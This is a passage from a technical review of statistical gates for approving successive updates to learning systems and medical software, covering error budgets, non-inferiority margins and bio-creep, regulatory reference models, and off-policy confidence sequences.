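where n is fixed in advance. The same inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, the average is no lower than μ − √(2 ln(1/β) / n). A candidate with gain μ therefore passes with probability at least 1 − β whenever

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

With δ = 0.05, the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] requires about 9,500 observations at the first update and 16,400 at the twentieth to give a 90% chance of approving an update with a gain of 0.05. The table applies the formula to twenty tests, each large enough to detect this gain.

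| Level of each test | Observations, first test | Observations, twentieth test | All twenty tests | Bound on the chance of any wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,400 | 8,400 | 169,000 | 100% |
| δ/20 | 12,600 | 12,600 | 252,000 | 5% |
| δ/[k(k + 1)] | 9,500 | 16,400 | 286,000 | under 5% |

Protecting the whole sequence takes about 50% more data if the operator knows the number of tests, and about 70% more otherwise. The increase is modest because the required sample size depends on the level only through a logarithm. Between the first and the twentieth test, the level falls by a factor of 210 and the sample grows by 73%. The size of the gain matters much more, since halving it quadruples the sample. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible data and a sharper test can require less.

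### Earning error allowance back

Under ordinary spending, the level used for a test cannot be reused, whatever the result. Online Fallback, one of the methods that Tian and Ramdas study, passes the level of every successful test on to later tests. In its simplest form, the whole level goes to the next test. Starting from the schedule above with δ = 0.05, three approvals in a row raise the fourth test's level from 0.25% to 4%. If the fourth candidate fails, the accumulated level is lost and the fifth test runs at its scheduled 0.17%.

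The family-wise guarantee still holds, although this seems too generous. If an approval was right, the test could not have produced a wrong approval, so it used none of its allowed error probability. If the approval was wrong, the error that the guarantee counts has already happened, so later tests can't increase the family-wise error rate.

In simulations, Online Fallback detected barely more true effects than ordinary spending when the effects were scattered at random, but noticeably more when they came at the start. Learning systems often make their largest gains early, so the second case may be more relevant to policy updates.

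Tian and Ramdas obtain larger improvements with ADDIS-Spending, which deducts from the error budget only when the evidence for an effect is middling, meaning neither fairly strong nor so weak that the test would never have passed. The proof requires independent tests, or tests that depend only on a known number of recent ones. Tian and Ramdas concede that independence is rare in practice, since neighbouring tests may share data and earlier results often suggest the next hypothesis. Both situations are common in policy updates.

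Alpha-investing gives up the family-wise guarantee so that the error budget can be replenished. The procedure in Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* starts with a small budget of permitted error, subtracts from it for each test, and adds to it after each success. A system that keeps finding improvements can therefore keep testing at useful significance levels. The method controls, roughly, the expected number of wrong approvals divided by the expected number of all approvals.

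*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that the ratio of the average number of wrong approvals to the average number of approvals can differ greatly from the average share of wrong approvals within a sequence. Suppose half of all sequences contain one wrong approval and no others, while the other half contain 99 correct approvals. The ratio of the averages is 0.5/50, or 1%, but the average share of wrong approvals is 50%. Both measures allow some errors in a long sequence of correct approvals, so neither supports the claim that the deployed policy never gets worse.

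An operator can also choose to bound the chance of an error only within a moving window of updates. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) mentions such a method for modifying machine-learning algorithms, in which a test's level returns to the budget once the test leaves the window. With a window of fifteen updates, the chance of an error stays small in any fifteen consecutive updates but may keep growing over the system's lifetime. Feng and colleagues use such windows for medical software.

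### The gate in experiments

Wu and colleagues ran two sets of simulations and one training experiment. The simulations use a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed share λ of it on each paired observation X, which multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX. The operator approves the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/α_k. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected wealth never grows, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches this threshold is at most α_k. Unlike the Hoeffding test, this test remains valid if the operator looks at the data repeatedly and stops early.

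The first simulation uses a program that computes integrals numerically. Its only setting is the number of intervals it divides the range into, with seven options from 8 to 64, and its score is the share of 36 known integrals that it solves to a given accuracy. Each run starts at 16 intervals and lasts 40 rounds. In each round, a random proposal moves the setting one or two steps up or down, and a quick screening compares the current and proposed settings on eight integrals. One rule adopts every proposal that passes the screening. Two other rules add a test on fresh draws, one at 5% every time and the other at δ/[k(k + 1)] with δ = 0.05. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs with an error tolerance of 0.001.

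| Rule | Runs with a wrong approval | Integrals solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Fresh test, 5% each | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Fresh test, error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Neither the gate with an error budget nor the rule without one made a wrong approval in 2,000 runs. The gate used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone, and the rule without a budget used slightly fewer than the gate. The benefit came from testing on fresh data, and the experiment gives no evidence that dividing an error budget helps. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone also made no errors and reached the same final score as the gate, which used more than three times as many evaluations.

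The second simulation draws each candidate's true gain at random. When past success does not influence later proposals, the gain is large (0.25 or 0.10, depending on the setting) with probability 25%, 0.05 with probability 20%, zero with probability 30%, and −0.10 with probability 25%. Each observation is +1 or −1, and a test may use at most 512 of them. Each setting again has 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

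| Large gain | Level of each test | Runs with a wrong approval | Good updates approved per run | Final utility | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 | 6,737 |

The stricter rule made fewer errors but ended with lower utility, by about 4% when large gains were 0.25 and 74% when they were 0.10. The pattern was the same in two further settings, in which success makes later large gains more likely.

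Testing each candidate at 5% also produced far fewer errors than expected from the 64% at the start of this section. On average, about four candidates with no effect passed the screening in each run, and the betting test approved roughly 1% of them. With only three looks at the data, the test was much stricter than its nominal 5%. An operator using such a cautious test has less to gain from an error budget.

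The choice of test also explains part of the lost utility. For a candidate with a gain of 0.10, the test had a 28.7% chance of approval at a level of 5% and a 4.6% chance at the stricter level that the schedule sets for the tenth test. The best possible test with 512 observations would have had chances of 73.3% and 14.6%. A better test could therefore have approved such candidates much more often, but at the stricter level no test could have approved them reliably without more data.

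The third experiment applied the gate to an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After initial training, Wu and colleagues trained three new versions from the same model, each with a different learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They chose the version with the best accuracy on a development set. They then compared it with the model it started from, using 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The test counts only images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If the new model is no better, it should classify at most half of these correctly on average.

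The first candidate won 3,941 of these cases and lost 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and replaced its parent. The second candidate, trained from the new incumbent, had gained 0.4 points on the development set. In the test it won 401 cases and lost 405, so it did not replace the incumbent. On a third set of images, not used in either decision, the first candidate was 12.0 points better than its parent and the second was 0.04 points better than its own.

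Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training. Labelled data was the larger burden, because the test pool held 49,968 images, almost as many as the training set. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two tests are too few to reveal much about its error rate. Testing at the 5% level would have led to the same two decisions.

Wu and colleagues also rechecked improvements from their earlier experiments and no longer count several of them as certified. In one case, the reported average gain of 0.606, on a scale from −1 to 1, came from only 10 or 12 observations. Under the simplest assumptions about the test, the lower bound on the gain was between −0.34 and −0.23.

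### Harmless and harmful errors

The family-wise error rate counts approving an update that changes nothing the same as approving one that ruins the system. In the second simulation, the stricter rule gave up real improvements mainly to avoid harmless changes. Between 98.7% and 100% of its reduction in runs with a wrong approval came from runs whose only errors were approvals of updates with no effect. Even at 5% per test, no setting had more than one run in 2,000 with a harmful approval.

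This is a serious objection to using the family-wise error rate as the only measure of safety, but its strength depends on the candidates. The harmful candidates in the simulation all had a loss of 0.10, which is easy to distinguish from a gain. A candidate with a loss of 0.001 would pass almost as often as one with no effect, and many such losses could add up over a long sequence. In the integration task, every run with a wrong approval under screening alone contained at least one harmful update. The theorem limits how often errors happen but not how large they are, so before choosing the levels, an operator would do well to estimate how often candidates are slightly harmful rather than useless, and how much harm a single bad update could do.

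### Whether approvals must eventually stop

Levels with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so it becomes harder and harder for a good candidate to pass. Statisticians call this "alpha-death". Wu and colleagues prove a precise version of it. Suppose that test k would approve with probability at most α_k if its new data came from a candidate with no gain. Suppose also that no possible set of new data is more than C times as likely under the actual candidate as under one with no gain, with the same C for all tests. The actual candidate then passes test k with probability at most C · α_k. The expected number of approvals over all tests is therefore at most C · δ, so with probability one the approvals eventually stop.

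For tests with at most 512 observations of +1 or −1, C is 2⁵¹², and the bound on the number of approvals exceeds 10¹⁵². The result rules out an endless series of approvals but does not help predict when the series ends. It does not apply if the amount of data per test can grow without limit.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion for gates that classify proposed changes as safe or unsafe from features whose distributions overlap. If the error levels fall like 1/k^p with p > 1, the expected number of safe changes that pass is finite. Tian and Ramdas had proved the corresponding result for tests of a normally distributed quantity. Scrivens also finds that levels proportional to 1/(k ln² k), although their sum is finite, fall so slowly that approvals may continue indefinitely. This is compatible with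 the theorem of Wu and colleagues, because a normally distributed observation can favour an improvement by an arbitrarily large factor, so the constant C that the theorem requires does not exist.

For a finite number of proposals, Scrivens calculates the maximum number of safe changes that any such gate can pass on average. If the two distributions are normal and lie one standard deviation apart, and the error levels add up to 1, that maximum is 9 of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000, and 87 of a million. If the levels add up to 0.05, as in the earlier examples, it is about 1 of 100. These numbers are low because the gate measures each change only once, with fixed precision. Where the overlap comes from measurement noise, more data reduce it. Averaging 25 independent measurements would put the distributions five standard deviations apart and raise the maximum from about 1 of 100 to about 96.

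On a fixed score between 0 and 1, at most twenty updates can each add 0.05, so gains must become ever smaller for improvement to continue indefinitely. By the Hoeffding formula, detecting a gain of 0.001 takes about 24 million paired observations at the first update and 41 million at the twentieth, compared with 21 million without any correction for multiple tests.

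## How small permitted losses accumulate

An approval rule that requires proof of improvement rejects some candidates that operators would want. For example, a retrained model that only matches the old one's performance will almost never pass, even if it runs faster or needs cheaper inputs. Operators therefore often set a non-inferiority margin, ε, the performance loss allowed in one update, and approve a candidate if the data show that it is less than ε worse than the incumbent.

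If every approval is correct, each update satisfies J(π_k) ≥ J(π_{k−1}) − ε. Over k updates this gives only

J(π_k) ≥ J(π₀) − kε.

If each approved update may lower accuracy by up to ε = 0.01, twenty approvals can take a system's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65. None of these approvals counts as an error under the rule, so the family-wise error rate can be zero while the system steadily gets worse.

Stricter error levels do not prevent small losses from accumulating, because they only reduce the chance of approving a loss larger than ε. Collecting more data can make the accumulation worse, because a larger test can approve losses closer to the full margin. In the Hoeffding test for paired observations, a margin of ε has the same effect as adding ε to the candidate's true gain. At a 5% error level with ε = 0.01, the test needs about 211,000 observations to have a 90% chance of approving a candidate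 exactly as good as the incumbent. With four times as many observations, it has the same chance of approving a candidate that is worse by half the margin.

The operator could divide a fixed total loss among the updates, as it would an error budget, but this requires far more data. The required sample grows in proportion to 1/ε² as the permitted loss ε shrinks, but only logarithmically as an error budget is divided. Limiting the total loss over twenty updates to 0.01 leaves a margin of 0.0005 for each, and a candidate equal to the incumbent then needs 84 million observations per test instead of 211,000. The operator can limit the decline with less data by changing the policy with which it compares each candidate.

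### Losses that alternate between two measures

Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one that passed, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues study the same effect in medical software, where a company can propose updates far more often than it could propose new drugs.

They define an acceptable update for software with several measures of performance m₁, …, m_K, each with its own margin ε_i. A new model f′ is an acceptable update to f if

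- m_i(f′) ≥ m_i(f) − ε_i for every measure, and
- m_i(f′) > m_i(f) for at least one measure.

The second condition rules out any decline when there is only one measure. With two measures, however, a candidate can pass by improving one slightly and worsening the other by the full margin, and the next candidate can do the reverse.

ContaCT, one of the products that Feng and colleagues discuss, flags brain scans that may show a blocked large vessel. It flagged 87% of true cases (its sensitivity) and left 89% of other scans unflagged (its specificity). Suppose a series of updates started from these values, with a margin of 0.05 on both measures.

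| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change from predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.87 | 0.89 | |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | +0.01, −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.05, +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.01, −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.05, +0.01 |

Every update is acceptable relative to its predecessor, but the second is already worse than the original on both measures. After ten updates, sensitivity is 0.67 and specificity is 0.69. This could not happen with margins of zero, because each model would be at least as good as its predecessor on every measure.

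A company may propose such a series without intending any harm. It may want a model that uses fewer input variables or is easier to interpret, or it may repeatedly overfit its training data. Feng and colleagues also note that drug and device companies have used trivial changes to extend patents or to make comparison harder for competitors. They therefore allow the company to propose any model, including ones designed in response to earlier test results.

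### Four approval rules

The two simplest rules differ only in which model they compare a candidate against. The Baseline rule approves a candidate that passes a test of acceptability at the 5% level against the first approved model. A manufacturer could defend this rule by pointing out that the law only requires the software to be better than care without it. The Reset rule applies the same test against the latest approved model, which encourages improvement but permits bio-creep. Neither rule limits the errors over a whole sequence of updates.

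The third rule, BAC (for "bad approval count"), compares each candidate with every model approved so far. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is an unacceptable update to at least one of those models, so approving a model that is fine relative to its predecessor but worse than the original counts as an error. The rule keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of W time steps below a chosen α.

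1. When the company proposes a model, assign the test an error level, such that the levels of all tests in the current window add up to at most α.
2. Compare the candidate with the approved models in order, from the oldest to the latest, and stop at the first comparison it fails.
3. If it fails, try again as new data arrive, up to a maximum waiting time and within the same error level. If another model wins approval in the meantime, add a comparison with that one.
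4. Approve the candidate only if it passes every comparison.

Each comparison can use the full error level of the test, however many comparisons there are. A bad candidate is approved only if it passes every comparison it should fail, and its chance of passing the first of these is at most the error level. The order also helps good candidates, because the oldest model is the easiest to beat if the models have been improving.

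As long as the rule makes no bad approval, every measure stays within its margin of the highest value that any approved model has reached, so the total decline is at most ε rather than kε. A mistaken approval also does less lasting damage under BAC than under Reset, because BAC keeps the earlier, better models in the comparison instead of making the bad model the standard for the next candidate.

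The window limits how long this protection lasts. With α = 0.2 and W = 15, the values that Feng and colleagues use, the rule permits two or three bad approvals on average over 200 time steps. An unlimited window would avoid this, but the levels would shrink until almost no update could pass.

The fourth rule, BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), tolerates more errors if the software keeps improving. Besides approving models, it names some of them as benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved model that has passed a test of superiority, with no margin, over the previous benchmark. The rule limits two ratios within each window:

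- expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks) ≤ α
- expected bad benchmarks / (1 + expected new benchmarks) ≤ α′

Each new benchmark therefore restores some of the error allowance, as in alpha-investing. Feng and colleagues put benchmarks in the denominator because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two models, each acceptable relative to the other. Switching does not inflate the number of benchmarks, since each must be better than the last. If every update changed performance by one unit up or down, a ratio of bad approvals below one half would mean, roughly, that the current model is no worse than the first. This interpretation fails when harmful updates lower performance by more than good updates raise it.

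### How the rules performed

Feng and colleagues compared the four rules in simulations of a yes-or-no diagnosis, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity. They also included two extreme rules, one that never changes the first model and one that approves every change. They ran each simulation 50 times. Four of the simulations had a constant patient population.

The first experiment lasted 200 time steps and was designed to produce bio-creep. Each proposal was 0.025 worse than the current model on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating between the two. Two successive approvals therefore lowered both measures by 0.0125. The test data started at 200 observations per step and grew by ten at each step, which made small differences easier to detect.

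The second simulation lasted 100 steps. The proposed models improved for the first fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The third lasted 40 steps. The company kept refitting the same type of statistical model to a growing dataset, so the gains were large at first and then levelled off. The fourth lasted 20 steps, and each proposal was a 4% improvement on the model in use.

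The table gives sensitivity. Specificity showed a similar pattern.

| Rule | Deteriorating proposals, final value | Alternating proposals, final value | Growing dataset, average over the run | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
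| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

When the proposals deteriorated, Reset lost about 7 percentage points on each measure, more than the margin for a single update. It approved nearly ten models per run, counting the first. BAC and BABR approved about two and ended within about one percentage point of the original. Baseline also prevented most of the decline because the original model was the best one available.

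Baseline did badly with alternating proposals. The proposals were already far better than the first model when they began to decline, so they kept passing. Baseline approved 43 models per run and made more than six bad approvals in the worst window. Reset did best. Like BAC and BABR, it rejected nearly all the declining proposals, but its tests were less strict, so it approved more of the improvements.

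In the other two simulations, the stricter rules, BAC and BABR, approved good models later than Reset did. An allowance of 0.2 per window, spread evenly, gives each test a significance level of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. The delay did little lasting harm when the dataset was growing, because a rule that cannot detect a small gain can still approve an update once the gain over the old model is large. All the rules that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of at least 0.95.

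Waiting does not help when each proposal builds on the model in use, as in the fourth simulation, because a late approval also delays everything after it. BAC's average sensitivity there was 0.018 below Reset's. Feng and colleagues report a 4% difference between the final models under Reset and BABR, but their results table lists 0.802 for both, so the loss seems to have come from slower progress before the end. BABR gained only 0.004 over BAC, even though fast improvement in this simulation let it regain error allowance.

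These results show that bio-creep can happen under a plausible rule, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to cause bio-creep, and Reset caused few problems in the next three. BAC made no bad approvals in the first simulation, but 50 runs without an error are compatible with an error in up to about 6% of runs. Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that, instead of a fully automatic process, human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

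### Choosing the reference

Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over its first ten updates, and candidates then start to get worse. The table shows how low accuracy can fall even if every approval is correct. Accuracy is the only measure, and the rule requires non-inferiority but not improvement.

| Reference and margin | Lowest accuracy after 10 more updates | After 30 more updates |
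|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ε = 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Predecessor, ε = 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Both, ε = 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Every earlier approved policy, ε = 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Predecessor, no loss tolerated | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Comparing each update with the baseline limits the total loss relative to that baseline, but a single update can still erase everything gained since the start. Comparing only with the predecessor limits the loss from each update, but these losses can keep accumulating unless the margin is zero. Using both comparisons allows a gradual decline to the limit set by the baseline. Later gains are protected only by a zero margin or by comparison with every earlier approved policy. A zero margin, however, rejects candidates that match the incumbent or improve on it too little to detect. For an operator who needs some tolerance, comparing with every earlier approved policy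 seems the best of these choices, provided that the operator has the resources to run the comparisons.

When software only makes predictions, the same labelled scans can usually test any number of stored models, because a prediction does not change which scans arrive. The error level needs no correction when a candidate must pass two comparisons, for the reason given for BAC. By the Hoeffding formula, keeping a 90% chance that a good candidate passes both takes about 14% more data than a single comparison, even if both are equally hard.

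When a policy generates its own data, comparing it with an old reference policy takes more data as the two diverge. In the shop, the baseline policy offers the discount with probability 0.8. While the incumbent offers it with probability 0.3, the largest importance weight for evaluating the baseline is 2.7. If a later incumbent offers it with probability 0.05, that weight is 16. The Hoeffding bound is then six times as wide, and the shop needs 36 times as many visitors to restore its earlier width. The shop could instead keep sending some visitors to the baseline policy, but they would keep getting offers that it has found to be worse.

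Thomas and colleagues avoid collecting more data about the baseline by comparing every candidate with a fixed floor, J_min, which they set to an estimate of the initial policy's return. Any error in that estimate affects every later test. If the estimate is 0.003 too low, so is the floor for all forty updates. Like any comparison with the baseline, a fixed floor also leaves later gains unprotected.

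The operator can reduce this second problem by raising the floor after each approval to the lower confidence bound on the new policy's return. In the shop's first update, the exact bound was 0.066 for a candidate with an estimated return of 0.085, so the floor would rise from 0.060 to 0.066. The remaining 0.019 of the estimated gain is at risk until more data justify a higher bound. The floor never falls, and if the error levels of all the tests add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ no deployed policy has a return below the floor in force when it passed.

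### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer can get a series of changes to medical software authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, followed by an August 2025 edition) recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, and assessing the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. The recommendations are not binding, and the manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, including any margin. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that the changed device should remain as safe and effective as the version without any of the changes, which makes the original the main standard. The rule is stricter in the 510(k) procedure, in which a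 manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. A modified version can become a reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code published by the European Commission, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, the reference can be any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication, or one that has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and whose report the EU's AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.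 The new model must not score higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The appendix that defines these terms does not limit the sum of such increases over a series of models, and a newly assessed model can become the reference for the next one. However, its own risks must first have been judged acceptable, which sets a fixed minimum level of safety if the criteria for acceptable risk stay the same. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment that it had skipped.

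## Testing a policy on data that helped to choose it

The error-budget theorem requires every test to be valid whatever happened before it. An operator can ensure this by testing each candidate on fresh data, but the twenty tests in the earlier example needed about 252,000 observations, each used only once. Operators therefore have good reason to reuse old test data. Whether this is safe depends on what the old data influenced.

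Test data that influenced the choice of the candidate undermine the safety guarantee. The behaviour policy can depend on earlier data without causing this problem, provided that the operator records its action probabilities and fixes the candidate before the test data arrive.

### When the behaviour policy depends on earlier data

Let H be everything recorded before a given test trajectory, including earlier purchases and test results. The behaviour policy π_b for that trajectory may depend on H in any way, but the operator fixed the candidate π_c before the first test trajectory. Given H, π_b is an ordinary fixed policy, so the calculation for a single update applies to this trajectory:

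E[w(τ) · R(τ) | H] = Σ P_b(τ) · [P_c(τ) / P_b(τ)] · R(τ) = J(π_c).

The behaviour policy cancels, so the weighted return has mean J(π_c) whichever policy the operator chose based on H. The average over any fixed number of trajectories has the same mean.

In the shop, the candidate offers the discount with probability 0.3. If early sales led the shop to keep the original incumbent, the next visitor's weighted reward has a mean of 0.085, as before. If those sales led the shop to switch to an even split, the weights become 0.6 with the discount and 1.4 without it, and the mean is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.085 again.

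For this to work, each trajectory needs a label identifying the policy that generated it. The log must also record each action and the probability that the policy gave it at the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems at Adobe that recommend offers and advertisements to returning users, with one labelled trajectory per user.

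The calculation fails if π_c depends on the trajectory it is weighting, because π_c then changes from one term of the sum to the next. Suppose a shop has two offers that each sell to 10% of visitors. It shows each offer to 100 people and picks whichever sold more. On average, the chosen offer will have sold to about 11.7% of the people who saw it, although its true rate is 10%.

### The bias of plain averages

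Adaptive collection can bias an unweighted estimate even when the operator evaluates one fixed action. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A learner tries it once, and tries it again only if the first reward was 1.

| Outcome | Probability | Average reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the action's mean reward is 0.5. The learner collects no more data to correct a low first result, but it tries again after a high one, which tends to bring the average back toward the mean. If a shop drops a policy after a poor start and later uses that policy's average sales as a floor for new candidates, it will tend to set the floor too low.

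Weighting the rewards removes this bias, but only if the learner always has some chance of trying the action. Suppose it makes the second attempt with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The plain average then has an expected value of 0.40. If the operator divides the second reward by the probability of that attempt, counts 0 when there is no attempt, and averages over the two rounds, the expected value is exactly 0.5. The weighted estimate is noisier, because a second reward that follows a failure is multiplied by ten.

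An estimate with the right mean still needs a valid margin of error. The usual formulas assume independent observations, but under adaptive collection an early purchase can change every later weight. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) warns that this dependence, together with action probabilities that shrink as the learner settles on one action, can bias standard estimates and make ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value too often. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) compares four popular interval methods. Two assume a fixed behaviour policy and two allow it to adapt, but no standard method lets the evaluated policy adapt as well. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that nearly all interval methods assume the operator knows the evaluated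 policy in advance.

### Daedalus

Daedalus, which Thomas and colleagues built by repeating their batch algorithm, keeps the choice of candidate policy separate from the test data.

1. Start a list of approved policies that contains only the initial policy. Start an empty training set and an empty test set.
2. Use the training set to predict the return of every policy on the list, and pick the best.
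3. Run that policy for β trajectories. Add one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
4. Run the batch algorithm, which chooses one candidate on the training set and tests it against the floor J_min on the test set.
5. If the candidate passes, and its predicted return is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.
6. Go back to step 2.

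Daedalus never empties the training set, because the safety test is valid no matter how the search works. The predictions in steps 2 and 5 use a version of importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights. Dividing makes the predictions less noisy but slightly biased. The bias is acceptable because the safety test does not rely on these predictions.

Step 5 empties the test set only after an approval. If a candidate fails, the next one is tested on the same trajectories plus a new batch. This reuse is mostly harmless because a failure leaves the list unchanged, so the next candidate is the one the search would have produced without the test. By the union bound, if a run of m tests starts with an empty test set and ends at the first approval, the chance that this approval is wrong is at most mδ.

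Thomas bounds the probability of adding at least one policy below the floor in k iterations by min{1, kδ}. The conference paper gives the bound as min{1, 2δ}, which can only be right for two iterations. The simple argument for kδ requires each test to err with probability at most δ given all earlier results. Reusing the test set after a failed test does not quite meet this condition, because the failure reveals something about the test set. An operator who wants the bound to hold exactly can empty the test set after every test.

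### Keeping the old test data

Emptying the test set means each new approval must start again from a single batch. Daedalus2 skips this step, so the test set keeps growing. It also uses the test set, along with the training set, to predict returns in steps 2 and 5.

The shop's first 8,000 test visitors might happen to like free delivery slightly more than visitors in general. This could help a candidate that offers free delivery to most people pass the first test, and the shop would then deploy it. The training data it collects could lead to a second candidate that offers free delivery even more often. Daedalus2 would test this second candidate on new visitors together with the original 8,000, whose unusual taste helped produce it. Thomas and colleagues compare this to choosing a hypothesis from an experiment's results and then testing it on the same results.

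They recommend Daedalus2 anyway. The old test data influence the next candidate mainly through whether the previous candidate passed, so they expect the resulting bias to be small, and the larger test set brings a big gain. Their exact bound is also so cautious that they expect its slack to far outweigh the bias. With that bound, Daedalus2 keeps its full guarantee until the policy first changes, because until then the initial policy has collected all the data.

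The experiments covered a small maze, mountain car, and a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. With an allowed error rate of 5%, Daedalus2 never approved a policy below the floor in the maze or the advertising task, and approved one less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car. It also learned faster than a single batch update. With 200 mountain car trajectories and either of the approximate bounds, one batch update reached a mean return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each improved policy collects data more like the data that even better policies would produce, which tightens the bounds on those policies.

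These error rates are only weak evidence that reuse is safe, because the floor stayed at the initial policy's estimated return throughout. Once the deployed policy is far above the floor, few plausible candidates lie below it, so even a biased test would rarely make a mistake. Testing against the incumbent instead would involve close decisions in every round. The advertising results also come from only ten trials. Because the experiments did not include Daedalus itself, they do not show how many extra errors came from reusing old data or how much speed the reuse added.

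### Watching a candidate while another policy runs

An operator can avoid this problem by fixing the candidate first, and can still look at the data as often as they like. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) describe a version of this approach, which they call "gated deployment", in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. While the incumbent serves users, the operator keeps updating an interval for how much better the candidate would do. The operator deploys the candidate once the whole interval lies above zero, and discards it if the whole interval falls below zero.

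An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not allow this. It is valid at one sample size chosen in advance, and an operator who checks it repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence satisfies the stronger condition

Pr(J(π_c) lies in the interval at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Karampatziakis and colleagues build it by betting, as in the test described earlier, but with a separate gambler for each value v that J(π_c) might have. After t visitors, the wealth of the gambler betting that J(π_c) is above v is

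K_t(v) = [1 + λ₁(w₁r₁ − v)] × … × [1 + λ_t(w_t r_t − v)],

where w_i and r_i are the i-th visitor's weight and reward. The stake λ_i can depend on earlier visitors but not on the i-th, and it stays between 0 and 1/v so that wealth cannot become negative. If v is the true value, each factor has a mean of 1 given the past, so, as in the earlier test, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The lower end of the interval is the smallest v whose gambler has not yet reached 1/δ. Gamblers who bet in the opposite direction give the upper end.

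The shop can use this to test whether its candidate exceeds the floor of 0.060. With a constant stake of 0.1, a visitor who buys nothing multiplies the wealth by 0.994, a discount buyer by about 1.03 and a free-delivery buyer by about 1.34. At the purchase rates given earlier, the wealth is about 4.5 after 1,000 visitors and reaches 20, the threshold for δ = 0.05, just after 2,000. The shop could choose its stake from the search data or adjust it as visitors arrive. A bad choice would delay the approval but could not make it invalid.

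The method of Karampatziakis and colleagues narrows the interval by adding a second bet, on the weights, whose mean is known to be 1. For gated deployment, they replace w_i r_i with w_i r_i − r_i, whose mean is the candidate's advantage over the incumbent. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where a policy guesses the digit and earns 1 if it is right. The candidate's true advantage was about 0.17. At 99% confidence, the interval rose above zero after an average of 657 observations over five runs. An A/B test, which divides users between the two policies, needed only 440 because the candidate's own rewards are less noisy than weighted rewards from another policy. But the A/B test took half of its observations from the untested candidate, and would have exposed as many users to a bad one.

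### Letting the behaviour policy change as well

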